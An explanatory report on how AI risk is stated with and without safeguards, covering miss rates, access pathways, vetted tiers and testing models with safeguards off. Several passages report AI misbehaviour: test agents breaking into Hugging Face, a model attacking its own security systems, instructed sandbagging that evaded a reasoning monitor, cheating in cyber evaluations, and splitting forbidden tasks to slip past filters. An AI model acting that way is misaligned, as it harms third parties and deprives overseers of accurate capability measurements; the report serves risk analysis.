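# Reporting AI risk with and without safeguards counted

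## What do gross and net risk mean for an AI system?

Gross risk is the risk an AI system would pose without its safeguards. Net risk is the risk that remains after accounting for them. A safeguard is any measure meant to lower risk, such as training a chatbot to refuse certain requests or security that stops thieves from copying the model.

The distinction between gross and net risk matters because developers of the most capable models test them for dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and then release them behind several safeguards. Readers told that "the risk is low" need to know whether that counts the safeguards. The risk may be low because the model lacks dangerous abilities, or because a filter blocks its harmful outputs. A broken filter or a stolen copy of the model would raise the risk only in the second case.

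### Risk and capability

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. When both can be quantified, the usual way to combine them is to calculate expected harm, the sum of each possible outcome's harm multiplied by its probability. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposed statistical model for tracking AI risk, adopts this definition and adds that the figure must refer to a stated period of time. Expected harm can mislead because it is the same, ten injuries, for a 1% chance of injuring 1,000 people and for the certainty of injuring ten. In *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, Srivastava (2026) points out that expected loss can be small while a severe outcome remains possible, and asks for a separate worst-case scenario alongside the average.

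Developers mostly measure capability rather than risk in this sense. They run a model on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, and record how many it completes. Suppose a model correctly answers 80% of the questions in a test on handling dangerous viruses. To estimate risk from that score, an analyst has to know how many people would try to misuse the model, how often its help would lead them to succeed, and how bad a success would be. A model that three researchers run on an isolated machine and one that anybody can download could both score 80%, but their risks would be very different.

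An uplift study gets somewhat closer by comparing how people perform a task with the model and with, for instance, only a search engine. It measures how much the model helps, but not how many people want that help for a harmful purpose.

Developers' safety policies focus mostly on capability. They set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must apply stronger safeguards. Bengio and colleagues note that these policies, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, typically contain no explicit numerical limit on risk. Under OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, Capabilities Reports assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, separate Safeguards Reports cover the protections, and an internal group reads both and judges the remaining risk. So when a developer describes a model's risk before safeguards, it is often using a capability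 finding in place of a risk estimate.

### The main kinds of safeguard

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) sorts safeguards by whether they act on the training data, the model, the system around the model, or the wider world. The following kinds come up most often.

- Data filtering removes hazardous material, such as some virology papers, from the training data so that the model does not learn it.
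- Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Developers use human ratings of its answers, and also attack the model themselves and train it to resist those attacks.
- Unlearning is further training that suppresses knowledge the model already has.
- Input and output filters are separate programs that scan requests and answers and block the harmful ones.
- Monitoring means watching conversations, or the model's written reasoning, for signs of misuse, so that staff can close an account.
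- Human approval puts a person between an action the system proposes and its execution.
- Isolation, or sandboxing, cuts a system off from the internet or from files it could damage.
- Access limits reserve a model, or its riskier functions, for customers whom the developer has vetted.
- Protection of model weights guards the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer.

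Data filtering, refusal training and unlearning affect the model's weights, so every copy of the model retains their effects, although an attacker may be able to undo some of them. Filters, monitoring and access limits operate outside the weights, so they don't protect a stolen copy.

None of these measures stops everything. Bengio and colleagues cite a crowdsourced project that gathered over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models, each of which made a model break its company's rules. A net figure therefore depends on how much a safeguard stops, not merely on whether one is in place.

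### Other names for gross and net

Outside AI, gross and net risk are usually called inherent and residual risk. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) define inherent risk as the internal and external risk factors that exist "in the absence of any management actions", and residual risk as the "portion of inherent risk that remains after management actions are implemented". The institute's *Glossary Comparison* (2024) shows that it first added both terms to its glossary in that edition.

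Applying the auditors' wording to AI requires deciding where the system ends and the safeguards begin, because choosing the training data and training the model at all are also management actions. Writers on AI draw that line in different places. Srivastava draws it at what he calls deployment controls, mechanisms outside the model's own judgement that limit what the system can do or how far harm spreads. He defines inherent risk as the potential harm of a pathway before counting those controls. Since a refusal comes from the model itself, the gross figure under this definition appears to already reflect the benefit of refusal training.

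*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) defines a "pre-mitigation model" as one that has no safety measures applied and refuses nothing, and a "post-mitigation model" as one that has gone through refusal training, filtering or similar steps. Gross risk measured without refusals can differ from gross risk measured on the same model with refusals left in.

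The most common terms in AI reports are "pre-mitigation" and "post-mitigation". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from 2023, promised a scorecard with the current level of each. The two are often not measured on the same scale. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers' policies commonly require a capability test before safeguards are applied and, afterward, either an analysis of residual risk or a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is safe enough in a stated setting. Because the first is a test result and the second is a judgement about harm, subtracting one from the other doesn't show how much the safeguards lowered risk.

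Definitions of net risk also differ in which safeguards they count. The auditors' definition subtracts actions that management has implemented. Srivastava subtracts only tested controls supported by evidence, and he asks for the remaining risk to be reported as an upper bound, or for an explicit statement that there is no estimate. He proposes this scheme in a preprint and writes that nobody has yet validated it in practice.

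### The basic formula

For one route to harm and one safeguard, the relation is short:

**net risk = gross risk × miss rate**

Suppose people make 200 attempts a year to cause a particular harm with a chatbot, and 5% of those attempts would succeed without a safeguard. Gross risk is then ten harmful events a year. A filter with a miss rate of 4%, meaning that it fails to stop 4% of harmful attempts, lets eight through. Of those, 5% succeed, so net risk is 0.4 events a year. The difference of 9.6 events a year is the safeguard credit, which is the reduction that a report claims for the filter.

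Srivastava writes the expected loss from misuse as the probability of an attempt, times the probability that an attempt succeeds given the controls, times the average severity of a success. The formula comes from dividing this product with the filter by the same product without it. If the filter changes neither the number of attempts nor their severity, those terms cancel, leaving the success rate with the filter divided by the success rate without it, which is the miss rate.

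Srivastava warns that the number of attempts depends on the system and its controls. A filter may put some people off, which makes the true net risk lower than the formula gives, but it may also make a determined user try again. A user who sends twenty differently worded requests, each with an independent 4% chance of slipping past the filter, gets at least one through about 56% of the time. Anyone who reports a miss rate therefore has to say whether it is per request or per person.

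The formula also covers only one pathway to harm, such as public access, vetted access, stolen weights or the developer's own use. If stolen weights add 0.5 harmful events a year to the example, the filter doesn't reduce them, because the thief runs the model without it. Gross risk over both pathways is then 10.5 events a year, and net risk is 0.4 plus 0.5, or 0.9 events a year. Multiplying 10.5 by 4% would give 0.42, less than half the correct figure.

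When two safeguards cover the same pathway, multiplying their miss rates gives the share of attempts that gets past both only if the safeguards fail independently. With miss rates of 10% and 20%, the product is 2%. Without assuming independence, the bounds that Srivastava uses allow that share to be anywhere from zero to 10%.

### Three meanings of "without safeguards"

The formula starts from a known gross figure, but in practice "without safeguards" can describe at least three different systems, and test results for one are a poor guide to the others.

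| System | Safeguards absent | Safeguards that may remain | Situation it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model, a version trained or adjusted not to refuse | Refusals, filters | Data filtering | Staff using an internal version |
| Released model with its filters off | Filters | Refusal training, data filtering | A filter outage, or a customer exempt from the filters |
| Model in an attacker's hands | Filters, monitoring, access limits, and refusals once the attacker removes them | Data filtering, in part | Theft, or a download of openly published weights |

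Developers often have to build a helpful-only model on purpose. Bowen and colleagues explain that a company may train a model for usefulness and refusal at the same time, so no earlier version without refusals exists. Testing a helpful-only model can still make gross risk look lower than it is. If the developer filtered virology papers out of the training data, the model will not recite them even if it never refuses, so the result already includes the benefit of that filtering.

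Switching off the released model's filters is a weaker test, because the tendency to refuse is trained into the model's weights. Bowen and colleagues found that models kept refusing in some runs of CyberSecEval 3, a set of cybersecurity tests from 2024, that Meta had described as "without guardrails". A refused task scores the same as a failed one, so such a test can make a capable model appear incapable. They also criticise Anthropic's use of the term "low-refusal" for test versions of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models, because the company did not define how rarely such a model refuses.

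An attacker's copy of a model may differ from both the version tested with safeguards and the version tested without them. Outsiders or insiders can steal the weights. Bowen and colleagues add that some companies let customers train a hosted model further, and that researchers have used this service to remove refusals without stealing the weights. An attacker with the weights can also try as often as he likes and connect the model to better tools than the testers used. A laboratory estimate of risk therefore only approximates the worst case, and it depends on elicitation, which means bringing out a model's full capability during a test. The estimate can also be too high, because a thief may lack the hardware or skill to get as much out of the model as its developer did.

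### Marginal risk subtracts something else

Reports on AI often also estimate marginal risk, the risk a system adds beyond what existing tools and other available models already make possible. Marginal risk is easy to confuse with net risk, but analysts calculate it by subtracting the harm that would happen without the system, rather than the harm that safeguards prevent.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates each step of a harmful scenario as it would happen without large language models, using historical frequencies, past incidents and expert judgement. It then estimates how much risk is added when attackers use these models. The method has a gap for scenarios in which an AI system itself escapes control, because those scenarios have no version without AI.

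A report can subtract both the risk that safeguards prevent and the baseline risk that would exist without the AI system. In the chatbot example, counting only the public-access pathway, if 3% of the 200 attempts would succeed with older tools, there would be six harmful events a year without the chatbot. With the chatbot and no filter there are ten, so the chatbot adds four. With the filter, eight attempts get the chatbot's help and produce 0.4 events, while the other 192 fall back on older tools and produce 5.76. The total is 6.16, so the chatbot adds 0.16.

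| | Events in which the chatbot helps | Events added beyond the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 10 | 4 |
| With the filter | 0.4 | 0.16 |

All four numbers describe one chatbot, and any of them could appear in a report under the heading "risk". A reader who sees only 0.16 cannot tell how much of the difference from ten is due to the filter and how much to the older tools. The record that Srivastava proposes includes both residual risk after controls and incremental loss, which is the loss with the system minus the loss in a stated baseline. He notes that incremental loss can be negative, as when an AI system replaces a more harmful way of doing the same work.

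Marginal risk also depends on the choice of baseline. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compares a world in which attackers make no significant use of AI with one in which all of them use it fully. Some developers instead compare a new model with models already on the market, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviews the practice of justifying deployment by risk relative to competitors. With that baseline, the marginal figure can fall even though the system hasn't changed. If a rival released an equally capable chatbot with no filter, the 3% in the example would rise to 5% and both marginal figures would drop to zero, but the gross figure would still be ten.

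## How can a net figure hide exposure?

Net risk is gross risk multiplied by a miss rate, so two very different systems can have the same net risk. Suppose a hypothetical System A would cause ten harmful events a year without safeguards, and its filter misses 10% of them. A hypothetical System B would cause 1,000 events a year, and its filter misses 0.1%. Both have a net risk of one event a year, so a reader who sees only the net figure cannot tell them apart.

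| Invented figures, in events a year | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Gross risk | 10 | 1,000 |
| Net risk | 1 | 1 |
| Net risk if the miss rate rises by one percentage point | 1.1 | 11 |
| Net risk if the miss rate doubles | 2 | 2 |
| Risk with no safeguards | 10 | 1,000 |

Each percentage point added to the miss rate raises net risk by 1% of gross risk, which is 0.1 events for A and 10 events for B.

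Whether to add one percentage point to both miss rates or to double them depends on how the filters fail. Adding a point multiplies B's miss rate by eleven and A's by only 1.1, while doubling leaves both systems at two events a year. Attackers who slowly learn a filter's weaknesses might double what gets through either one. During an outage, everything gets through, however good the filter is. If both filters are off for 1% of the traffic, A's miss rate rises to 10.9% and B's to about 1.1%. A's net risk is then 1.09 events a year and B's is 10.99.

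Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a gap of this kind in its classifiers, the filters it uses to block help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the classifiers did not run on chats with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, according to the blog ai.rud.is (2026). Webull reported that the company fixed it and found no evidence of misuse, but acknowledged concern that similar gaps could exist elsewhere. The added risk could be small, since contractors may be unlikely to build weapons. Still, any net figure from those months was too low if it assumed the classifiers covered all traffic.

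### Adding up the pathways

Most systems have several pathways to harm, each with its own gross risk and its own miss rate. Net risk is the sum over all of them:

**net risk = (gross risk of pathway 1 × its miss rate) + (gross risk of pathway 2 × its miss rate) + …**

The miss rate is 100% on a pathway with no safeguard. Suppose 50 of System B's 1,000 events would come through such a pathway and the other 950 through the public product. The filter reduces the 950 to 0.95 but does not affect the 50, so net risk is 50.95. A report that covered only the public product would give 0.95, which is correct for that product but less than a fiftieth of the total.

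The unguarded pathway makes up 5% of B's gross risk but 98% of its net risk, so improving the filter further barely reduces the total. If engineers cut the filter's miss rate to a tenth of its current level, the public product's net risk falls by 90%, from 0.95 to 0.095, but the total falls by less than 2%.

The sum also treats the pathways as separate, but someone the filter stops can try another pathway. If 1% of the 949 events the filter prevents happened on the unguarded pathway instead, net risk would be about 60 rather than 51.

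### Pathways outside the public product

Some developers publish their model weights for anyone to download. As with a stolen copy, only the safeguards built into the weights remain. Bowen and colleagues cite studies in which people trained the refusals away or got around them with jailbreaks, which are techniques for making a model break its rules. Data filtering and unlearning still help, as long as nobody trains the missing knowledge back in. The developer cannot recall downloaded copies, so it cannot repair weaknesses found in them later. A cautious analyst would therefore give no credit for refusals in published weights. Bowen and colleagues add that attacks developed on open models may also work on closed ones, so publishing one model could raise another model's miss rate.

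Someone who steals a model's weights is in much the same position as someone who downloads them. Security measures make theft less likely, and an analyst can credit them for that, but they do nothing once the thief has a copy. Bowen and colleagues note that companies may also keep versions without refusals for research. A thief who takes one of those has no refusals to remove.

People can copy a model's abilities without a break-in. In distillation, someone collects a model's outputs in bulk, often through thousands of fake accounts, and trains another model on them, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. The developer's filters screen the outputs the copier collects but have no effect on the finished copy. Anthropic blocked one known distillation technique on 1 September 2026, at first only for new accounts.

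Fine-tuning access lets customers train a hosted model further on their own data. It leaves more safeguards in place because the developer keeps the weights and can screen the training data, filter requests and answers, and close accounts. Researchers have used this access to remove refusals despite the screening. When Bowen and colleagues wrote their paper, Google's Vertex AI cloud service let customers fine-tune two Gemini 1.5 models with no restrictions on the data.

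A developer's own use of a model is easy to overlook because it begins before there is a public product. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyberattack abilities, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Limits on customers don't reduce the risk from internal use. The safeguards that can still apply are isolation, monitoring, human approval and restrictions on what staff and AI agents may access.

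This pathway led to real harm in 2026. During an OpenAI test called ExploitGym, which measures how well AI agents turn known software flaws into attacks, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it believes, based on later testing, that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident. If that is right, a net figure for OpenAI's public products could have been accurate and still have omitted this break-in. OpenAI now lists two pathways to severe cyber harm, malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself, and applies the second to internal development as well as public release.

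OpenAI also built a test that gave a model the chance to attack the security systems around it instead of doing its work. With production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs, and its successor GPT-6 Astra never did. Better training can evidently lower this risk in the model itself, though a test modelled on one past incident may miss other forms of the behaviour.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an internal model that Anthropic does not plan to release. Public misuse adds nothing to that model's net risk, so its risk must come from theft and internal use. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi (2026) writes that Anthropic disclosed an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

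### One model, several net figures

A developer can release one model as several products by giving vetted users a different version. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to the public and Claude Mythos 5.1 to organisations it had vetted. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the two have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards.

Fable's cyber filter first uses a probe on the model's internal activations to flag any traffic that looks related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines the flagged conversations, and the filter uses both results to decide whether to block a request. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers blocked requests. Because the filter triggered consistently across Anthropic's cyber capability tests, the company calls Fable's performance on cyber tasks "nearly identical" to that of Opus 4.8 and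 publishes no separate results for Fable.

Anthropic ran those tests on Mythos with the safeguards off. In one test, the model received crashes found in Firefox 147 and had to turn them into exploits, code that uses a flaw to take control of a program. It succeeded in 245 of 250 trials. Claude Opus 5, which is newer than the model that answers Fable's blocked requests, succeeded in 131.

Fable and Mythos have the same gross risk, since a thief would get the same weights under either name. Their net risks differ, and there are more than two net risks to count because access varies by user group. Members of Anthropic's programme for life scientists get looser biology limits, with all other safeguards in place. The programme for cybersecurity specialists, which was to add Mythos shortly after the launch, loosens the cyber limits. Any customer with an enterprise subscription can use Claude Security,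 a product built on Mythos that scans code for flaws and suggests repairs. The sum should include each of these groups as a separate pathway.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) repeated the arrangement in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that early testing showed about 60% fewer cyber blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the protection is as robust as before, but the drop in blocks can't confirm this, because a filter would block less if it were more precise or if it missed more harmful requests.

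OpenAI's vetted-access programme, Daybreak, has a lower tier called Blue and a higher one called Red. A help page from OpenAI shows how the safeguards varied by model and tier at the end of November 2026:

| Model | Ordinary users | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Reduced refusals |
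| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after separate approval |

Even one approved user can have two net figures, because refusals are reduced only for requests made with Daybreak on, and Daybreak is off by default.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) measured how the tiers affected an earlier generation of models. The company compiled requests for advanced work, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits, and counted how many each model completed. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its standard safeguards. With Blue access, which removed the filters around the model, it completed 2.0%, because the model itself still refused nearly everything. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0%, but it is a separately trained variant, so the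 jump doesn't show what loosening the limits on one fixed set of weights would do. The filters may matter most when an attacker has already got past the model's refusals, so the small rise from 1.5% to 2.0% doesn't show that they are useless.

Vetted users still face identity checks, monitoring, account security rules and legal undertakings. In September 2026, OpenAI also began requiring hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts. Vetting should reduce malicious attempts, but an employee can misuse approved access and an outsider can take over an approved account. People outside the company can hardly estimate the size of this risk. Fortune (2026) reported that the early testers with full access to Astra's cyber capabilities included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted access programme, and that OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

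The public product can become less capable while the model behind it becomes more capable. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choosing in 53.5% of attempts in an internal test on recent browser flaws, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also tightened the default limits and acknowledged that the new model was less useful than the old one for permitted cyber work. Someone who judged the model by its public behaviour could conclude that its cyber abilities had declined, while a Red customer or someone who stole the model would find that they had improved.

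### Determined attackers

Miss rates are usually averages over many requests or people, so they can hide a filter's failure to stop the most dangerous people. Suppose 10,000 people try to misuse System B, and its filter stops all 9,990 casual users but none of the ten who are skilled and persistent. The miss rate per person is 0.1%. If those ten account for half of the gross risk of 1,000 events a year, because they would also do more damage, net risk is 500 events a year instead of one. The basic formula gives the wrong answer because it assumes that the filter stops the most dangerous attempts as often as the others.

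OpenAI reports an average of this kind for Astra, which refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures cover only the model's own refusals, not the added protection from the filters around it. A miss rate of 8.5% could mean that every jailbreak works about once in twelve tries, or that 8.5% of jailbreaks work every time and the rest never do. In the second case, most attackers fail, but anyone who finds or reads about a working jailbreak can use it at will.

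A patient attacker may not need to send any request that the filter is supposed to stop. Anthropic hired the testing company Trajectory Labs, which spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards and sent over 6,500 requests. The testers never got a complete working exploit from Fable alone. But in ten sessions they split a forbidden task into small requests that Anthropic's policy allows, without showing Fable the target or the goal. Four of those sessions ended in a working exploit, with a less capable model supplying the critical steps.

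A per-request miss rate would count none of these as misses, because the policy permitted every request. Anthropic expects that less capable models could achieve comparable results unaided. That is a claim about marginal risk, and it does not show how often such a division of labour succeeds. Bowen and colleagues treat results from tests with safeguards on as only a lower bound on the harm an adversary could cause, since nobody can identify every future jailbreak.

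### One-word ratings

A rating such as "low" can hide whether safeguards or the model's own limits keep the risk down. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives that rating to two risks for different reasons. One is that the model helps people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic treats the model as capable of this and calls the risk low, "but still not negligible", because of filters, access controls, security and other protections. The other is that AI dramatically speeds up AI research. Anthropic rates this risk low because the model is not close to replacing its research staff and because its measurements show no sustained AI-driven doubling of the pace of progress.

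If every safeguard failed, the weapons rating would have to change, but the reasons for the research rating would still hold. In the invented example, the weapons risk is like System B and the research risk is like System A. Anthropic explains its reasons in the text, but readers who see only the ratings will miss them. The company also says it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold when the relevant safeguards are already in place. This saves effort, but it can leave readers with the least information about gross risk where the rating depends most on safeguards.

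A rating such as "low" can reflect doubts about the evidence. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low" for catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. It did this because recent incidents in cyber tests had made it less certain, though it believed its arguments probably still supported a lower rating. A risk can also have no rating. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August risk report gives offensive cyber use neither a chapter nor a formal rating, even though the subject influenced many other parts of the document.

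### Why net risk may still be the right measure

Developers and regulators decide about systems as people will use them, with safeguards included. On this view, net risk is what matters, because a gross figure describes a product that nobody is offering. OpenAI found that Astra had crossed its highest cyber capability threshold, then judged that the safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough to approve the model's release. A rule based on gross risk alone would give developers no reason to build better safeguards, and it could keep a useful model off the market even if its safeguards worked.

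This argument holds for the choice between A and B if the net figures account for the chance that safeguards fail. Suppose each system has a 1% chance of running for a whole year without its safeguards. Expected net risk is then 1.09 events a year for A and 10.99 for B, so a decision-maker can see that B is worse without the gross figures. The original figure of one event a year was too low for both systems, and far too low for B.

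The argument also supports counting every pathway. A deployed system includes its vetted customers, the staff who use it and the chance of theft, so the relevant figure for B with its unguarded pathway is 50.95, not 0.95. Since Anthropic decides separately who may use Fable and who may use Mythos, it needs a net figure for each. To account for determined attackers, the miss rate should be weighted by the harm each attempt could do. These are reasons to calculate net risk more carefully rather than abandon it.

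Net risk alone is not enough for decisions that change the safeguards, such as whether to publish the weights, admit more vetted users or spend more on security. Suppose Systems A and B each have a net risk of one harmful event a year, and the filter fails, so the operator has to choose between shutting the service down for a day and running it unprotected. A day without the filter would cause about 0.03 harmful events on average with System A and 2.7 with System B. An operator who knew only the net risk could not tell which system to shut down.

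## Is the figure without safeguards worth reporting, and how is it obtained?

Comparing System A with System B requires a gross figure for each. For a real model, testers approximate this figure by removing safeguards and measuring what the model then does. The result is usually a test score, such as the share of tasks completed, rather than the number of harmful events per year.

### Measuring a model without its safeguards

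Testers first choose which version of the model to examine, and the right choice depends on the pathway. To judge the risk of theft, they need the most capable weights the developer holds, even if it does not plan to release them. To judge the risk from vetted customers, they need the version those customers receive. Outside testers may have to test an early version. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results for GPT-6.2 Astra in December 2026, OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

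The next step is to remove the safeguards. A developer can turn off the filters for a tester without changing the model, and AISI has run cyber tests with the developers' classifiers off. Refusals are harder to remove because they are trained into the weights. The developer can either train a helpful-only version or test the ordinary version and correct the score for refusals.

OpenAI takes the second route in the biology tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It uses probes to identify refusals and then counts each refusal as a correct answer. One test has 60 multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge, the laboratory know-how that people rarely write down. Astra scored 63.33%, below the expert baseline of 80%, but 90.00% after the correction. The difference is 16 questions that it refused or only partly answered. Its score without refusals could fall anywhere between the two figures,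 depending on how many of the 16 it could have answered correctly. If it had got them right as often as the other 44, it would have scored about 86%, still above the baseline.

| OpenAI's test | Expert threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Errors in laboratory protocols, 108 questions | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
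| Tacit knowledge, 60 questions | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |

The correction changes the outcome only in the last row. It also works only for tests made of many separate questions. If a model refuses at the start of a simulated break-in that would take hours, counting the refusal as a success doesn't show whether it could have succeeded. Tests of that kind require a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

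The next step is elicitation, in which testers refine their prompts, give the model tools, and add scaffolding, which is software that lets a model work through a task over many steps. They can also allow more computing time or train the model further on similar tasks.

Finally, they run the tests and compare the scores with a threshold, usually one taken from human performance. Without this comparison, a score is hard to interpret. For example, Astra scored 55.78% on the virology test, while the 36 virology experts who took it averaged 22.1%. OpenAI set its threshold at 31% because an expert at the 80th percentile scores roughly that. Based on such results, it treats Astra as having "High" biological capability, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. It calls this a precaution, since studies of people working in a real laboratory might lead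 to a different conclusion.

### Why the score is a lower bound

A model may fail a task it can do because the testers didn't bring out its ability, so OpenAI calls its capability results a lower bound. Better prompts, further training, longer runs or different scaffolding could produce higher scores.

Time limits alone can make a large difference to test results. AISI's hardest cyber test, Zero Energy, is a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. With safeguards disabled, GPT-6.2 Astra took control of it in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median time was 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. If AISI had stopped each run after a day, at least half of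 GPT-6 Astra's successes would have counted as failures, greatly understating the model's ability. AISI also found that raising the limit on computing changes how fast the most advanced models appear to improve.

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI thinks the models can probably do more than even the Zero Energy results show, because they behaved in ways it had not seen before. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the test.

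A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. To test whether it could detect this, OpenAI told Astra to underperform on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge. Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read only the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate errors. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate errors under the same instructions. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring caught almost none from either model. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably.

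Astra did this because OpenAI told it to, so the experiment shows that it can do this, but not that it is inclined to. The result still weakens any claim that a model is safe because it scored badly. Counting refusals as correct answers doesn't solve this problem, because a sandbagging model gives wrong answers instead of refusing.

Other flaws can push a score up. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and a model that cheats can earn a point without the skill being tested. In Zero Energy, an error in the router's settings let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The simulated company had no security staff to respond to an attack, and AISI had turned off one of the Windows protections. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports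 a warning from Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. The results show the minimum the models can do, but only in a network like the simulated one.

Showing that a model is safe requires an upper bound on its abilities, and a lower bound can serve as one only if the testers elicit those abilities better than any attacker would. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that testers can probably outperform amateurs but might not match a state with specialised staff and a large budget. Testers have an advantage if they can use versions of the model that attackers can't get, but they lose it if someone steals the weights.

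### The case for reporting both figures

In March 2025 four researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, argued that developers should test each model before and after adding safeguards and report both results. Bowen and colleagues say that policymakers need the pair to decide who may have access to a model and what safety standards to require, and that either result alone can mislead. They consider whether a model is capable of causing harm and whether it refuses to, which gives four combinations:

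| | The model refuses dangerous requests | The model complies |
|---|---|---|
| **Capable of serious help** | Safe to use only while the refusals hold, so theft, fine-tuning and jailbreaks matter | Dangerous as released |
| **Not capable** | Little danger, with or without the refusals | Little danger yet, but a more capable successor would need better safeguards |

Both models in the left-hand column refuse, so a test of the finished product can't distinguish them. Publishing the weights of the one at the bottom left would do little harm, but publishing those of the one at the top left would let anyone remove the refusals and use the capabilities they block. A capability test without safeguards can distinguish these two models, but not the two in the top row.

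Bowen and colleagues also surveyed what the leading developers had disclosed by early 2025. They found that companies rarely tested a model both with and without safeguards, that their methods differed, and that many described their results too vaguely for a policymaker to use. For example, Meta reported tests "without guardrails" in which models still refused requests, and Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions without defining the term. The survey is now dated, since all of the models it covers have newer successors.

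The paper's case study compared four then-current models on chemistry. The researchers asked each model about 400 multiple-choice questions as a proxy for its dangerous capability. They then asked 39 open-ended questions that a safe model should refuse. OpenAI's GPT-4o complied with about 50% of them, and the other three models with 10–15%.

These percentages are imprecise because they are based on only 39 questions. GPT-4o answered about 20 of them and the other models between four and six. If the questions are a random sample of dangerous chemistry requests, the 95% margin of error on GPT-4o's rate is about 16 percentage points. The gap between GPT-4o and the rest is too large to be due to chance, but the differences among the other three could easily be.

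A compliance rate also doesn't measure the quality of the answers. Suppose one model complies with 50% of dangerous requests and gets 20% of its answers right, while another complies with 15% and gets 80% right. The first gives usable help on 10% of requests and the second on 12%, so the model that refuses more often is slightly more dangerous. The researchers therefore also needed to measure capability.

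However, their proxy for capability, a multiple-choice score, is weak. Picking the right answer from a list is easier than explaining a procedure or spotting what went wrong in a laboratory, so the score can overstate the practical help a model would give. It could also understate what the model knows if safety training makes it avoid some questions. The case study shows how a pair of figures can be used, but it doesn't measure how dangerous the four models would have been without safeguards.

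FAR.AI later measured the difference more directly on models with published weights, where anyone can remove the safeguards and test what remains. Its newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports a growing "safety gap" between the official version of such a model and a more dangerous version that attackers can produce from it.

### GPT-6 Astra with its cyber filters off

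In September 2026 AISI published a test of what GPT-6 Astra does on its own initiative without OpenAI's filters in place. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) gave the model difficult cybersecurity exercises in which earlier attempts had failed. The instructions named the parts of a network it was allowed to attack. Internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, so the model could attack outside targets instead.

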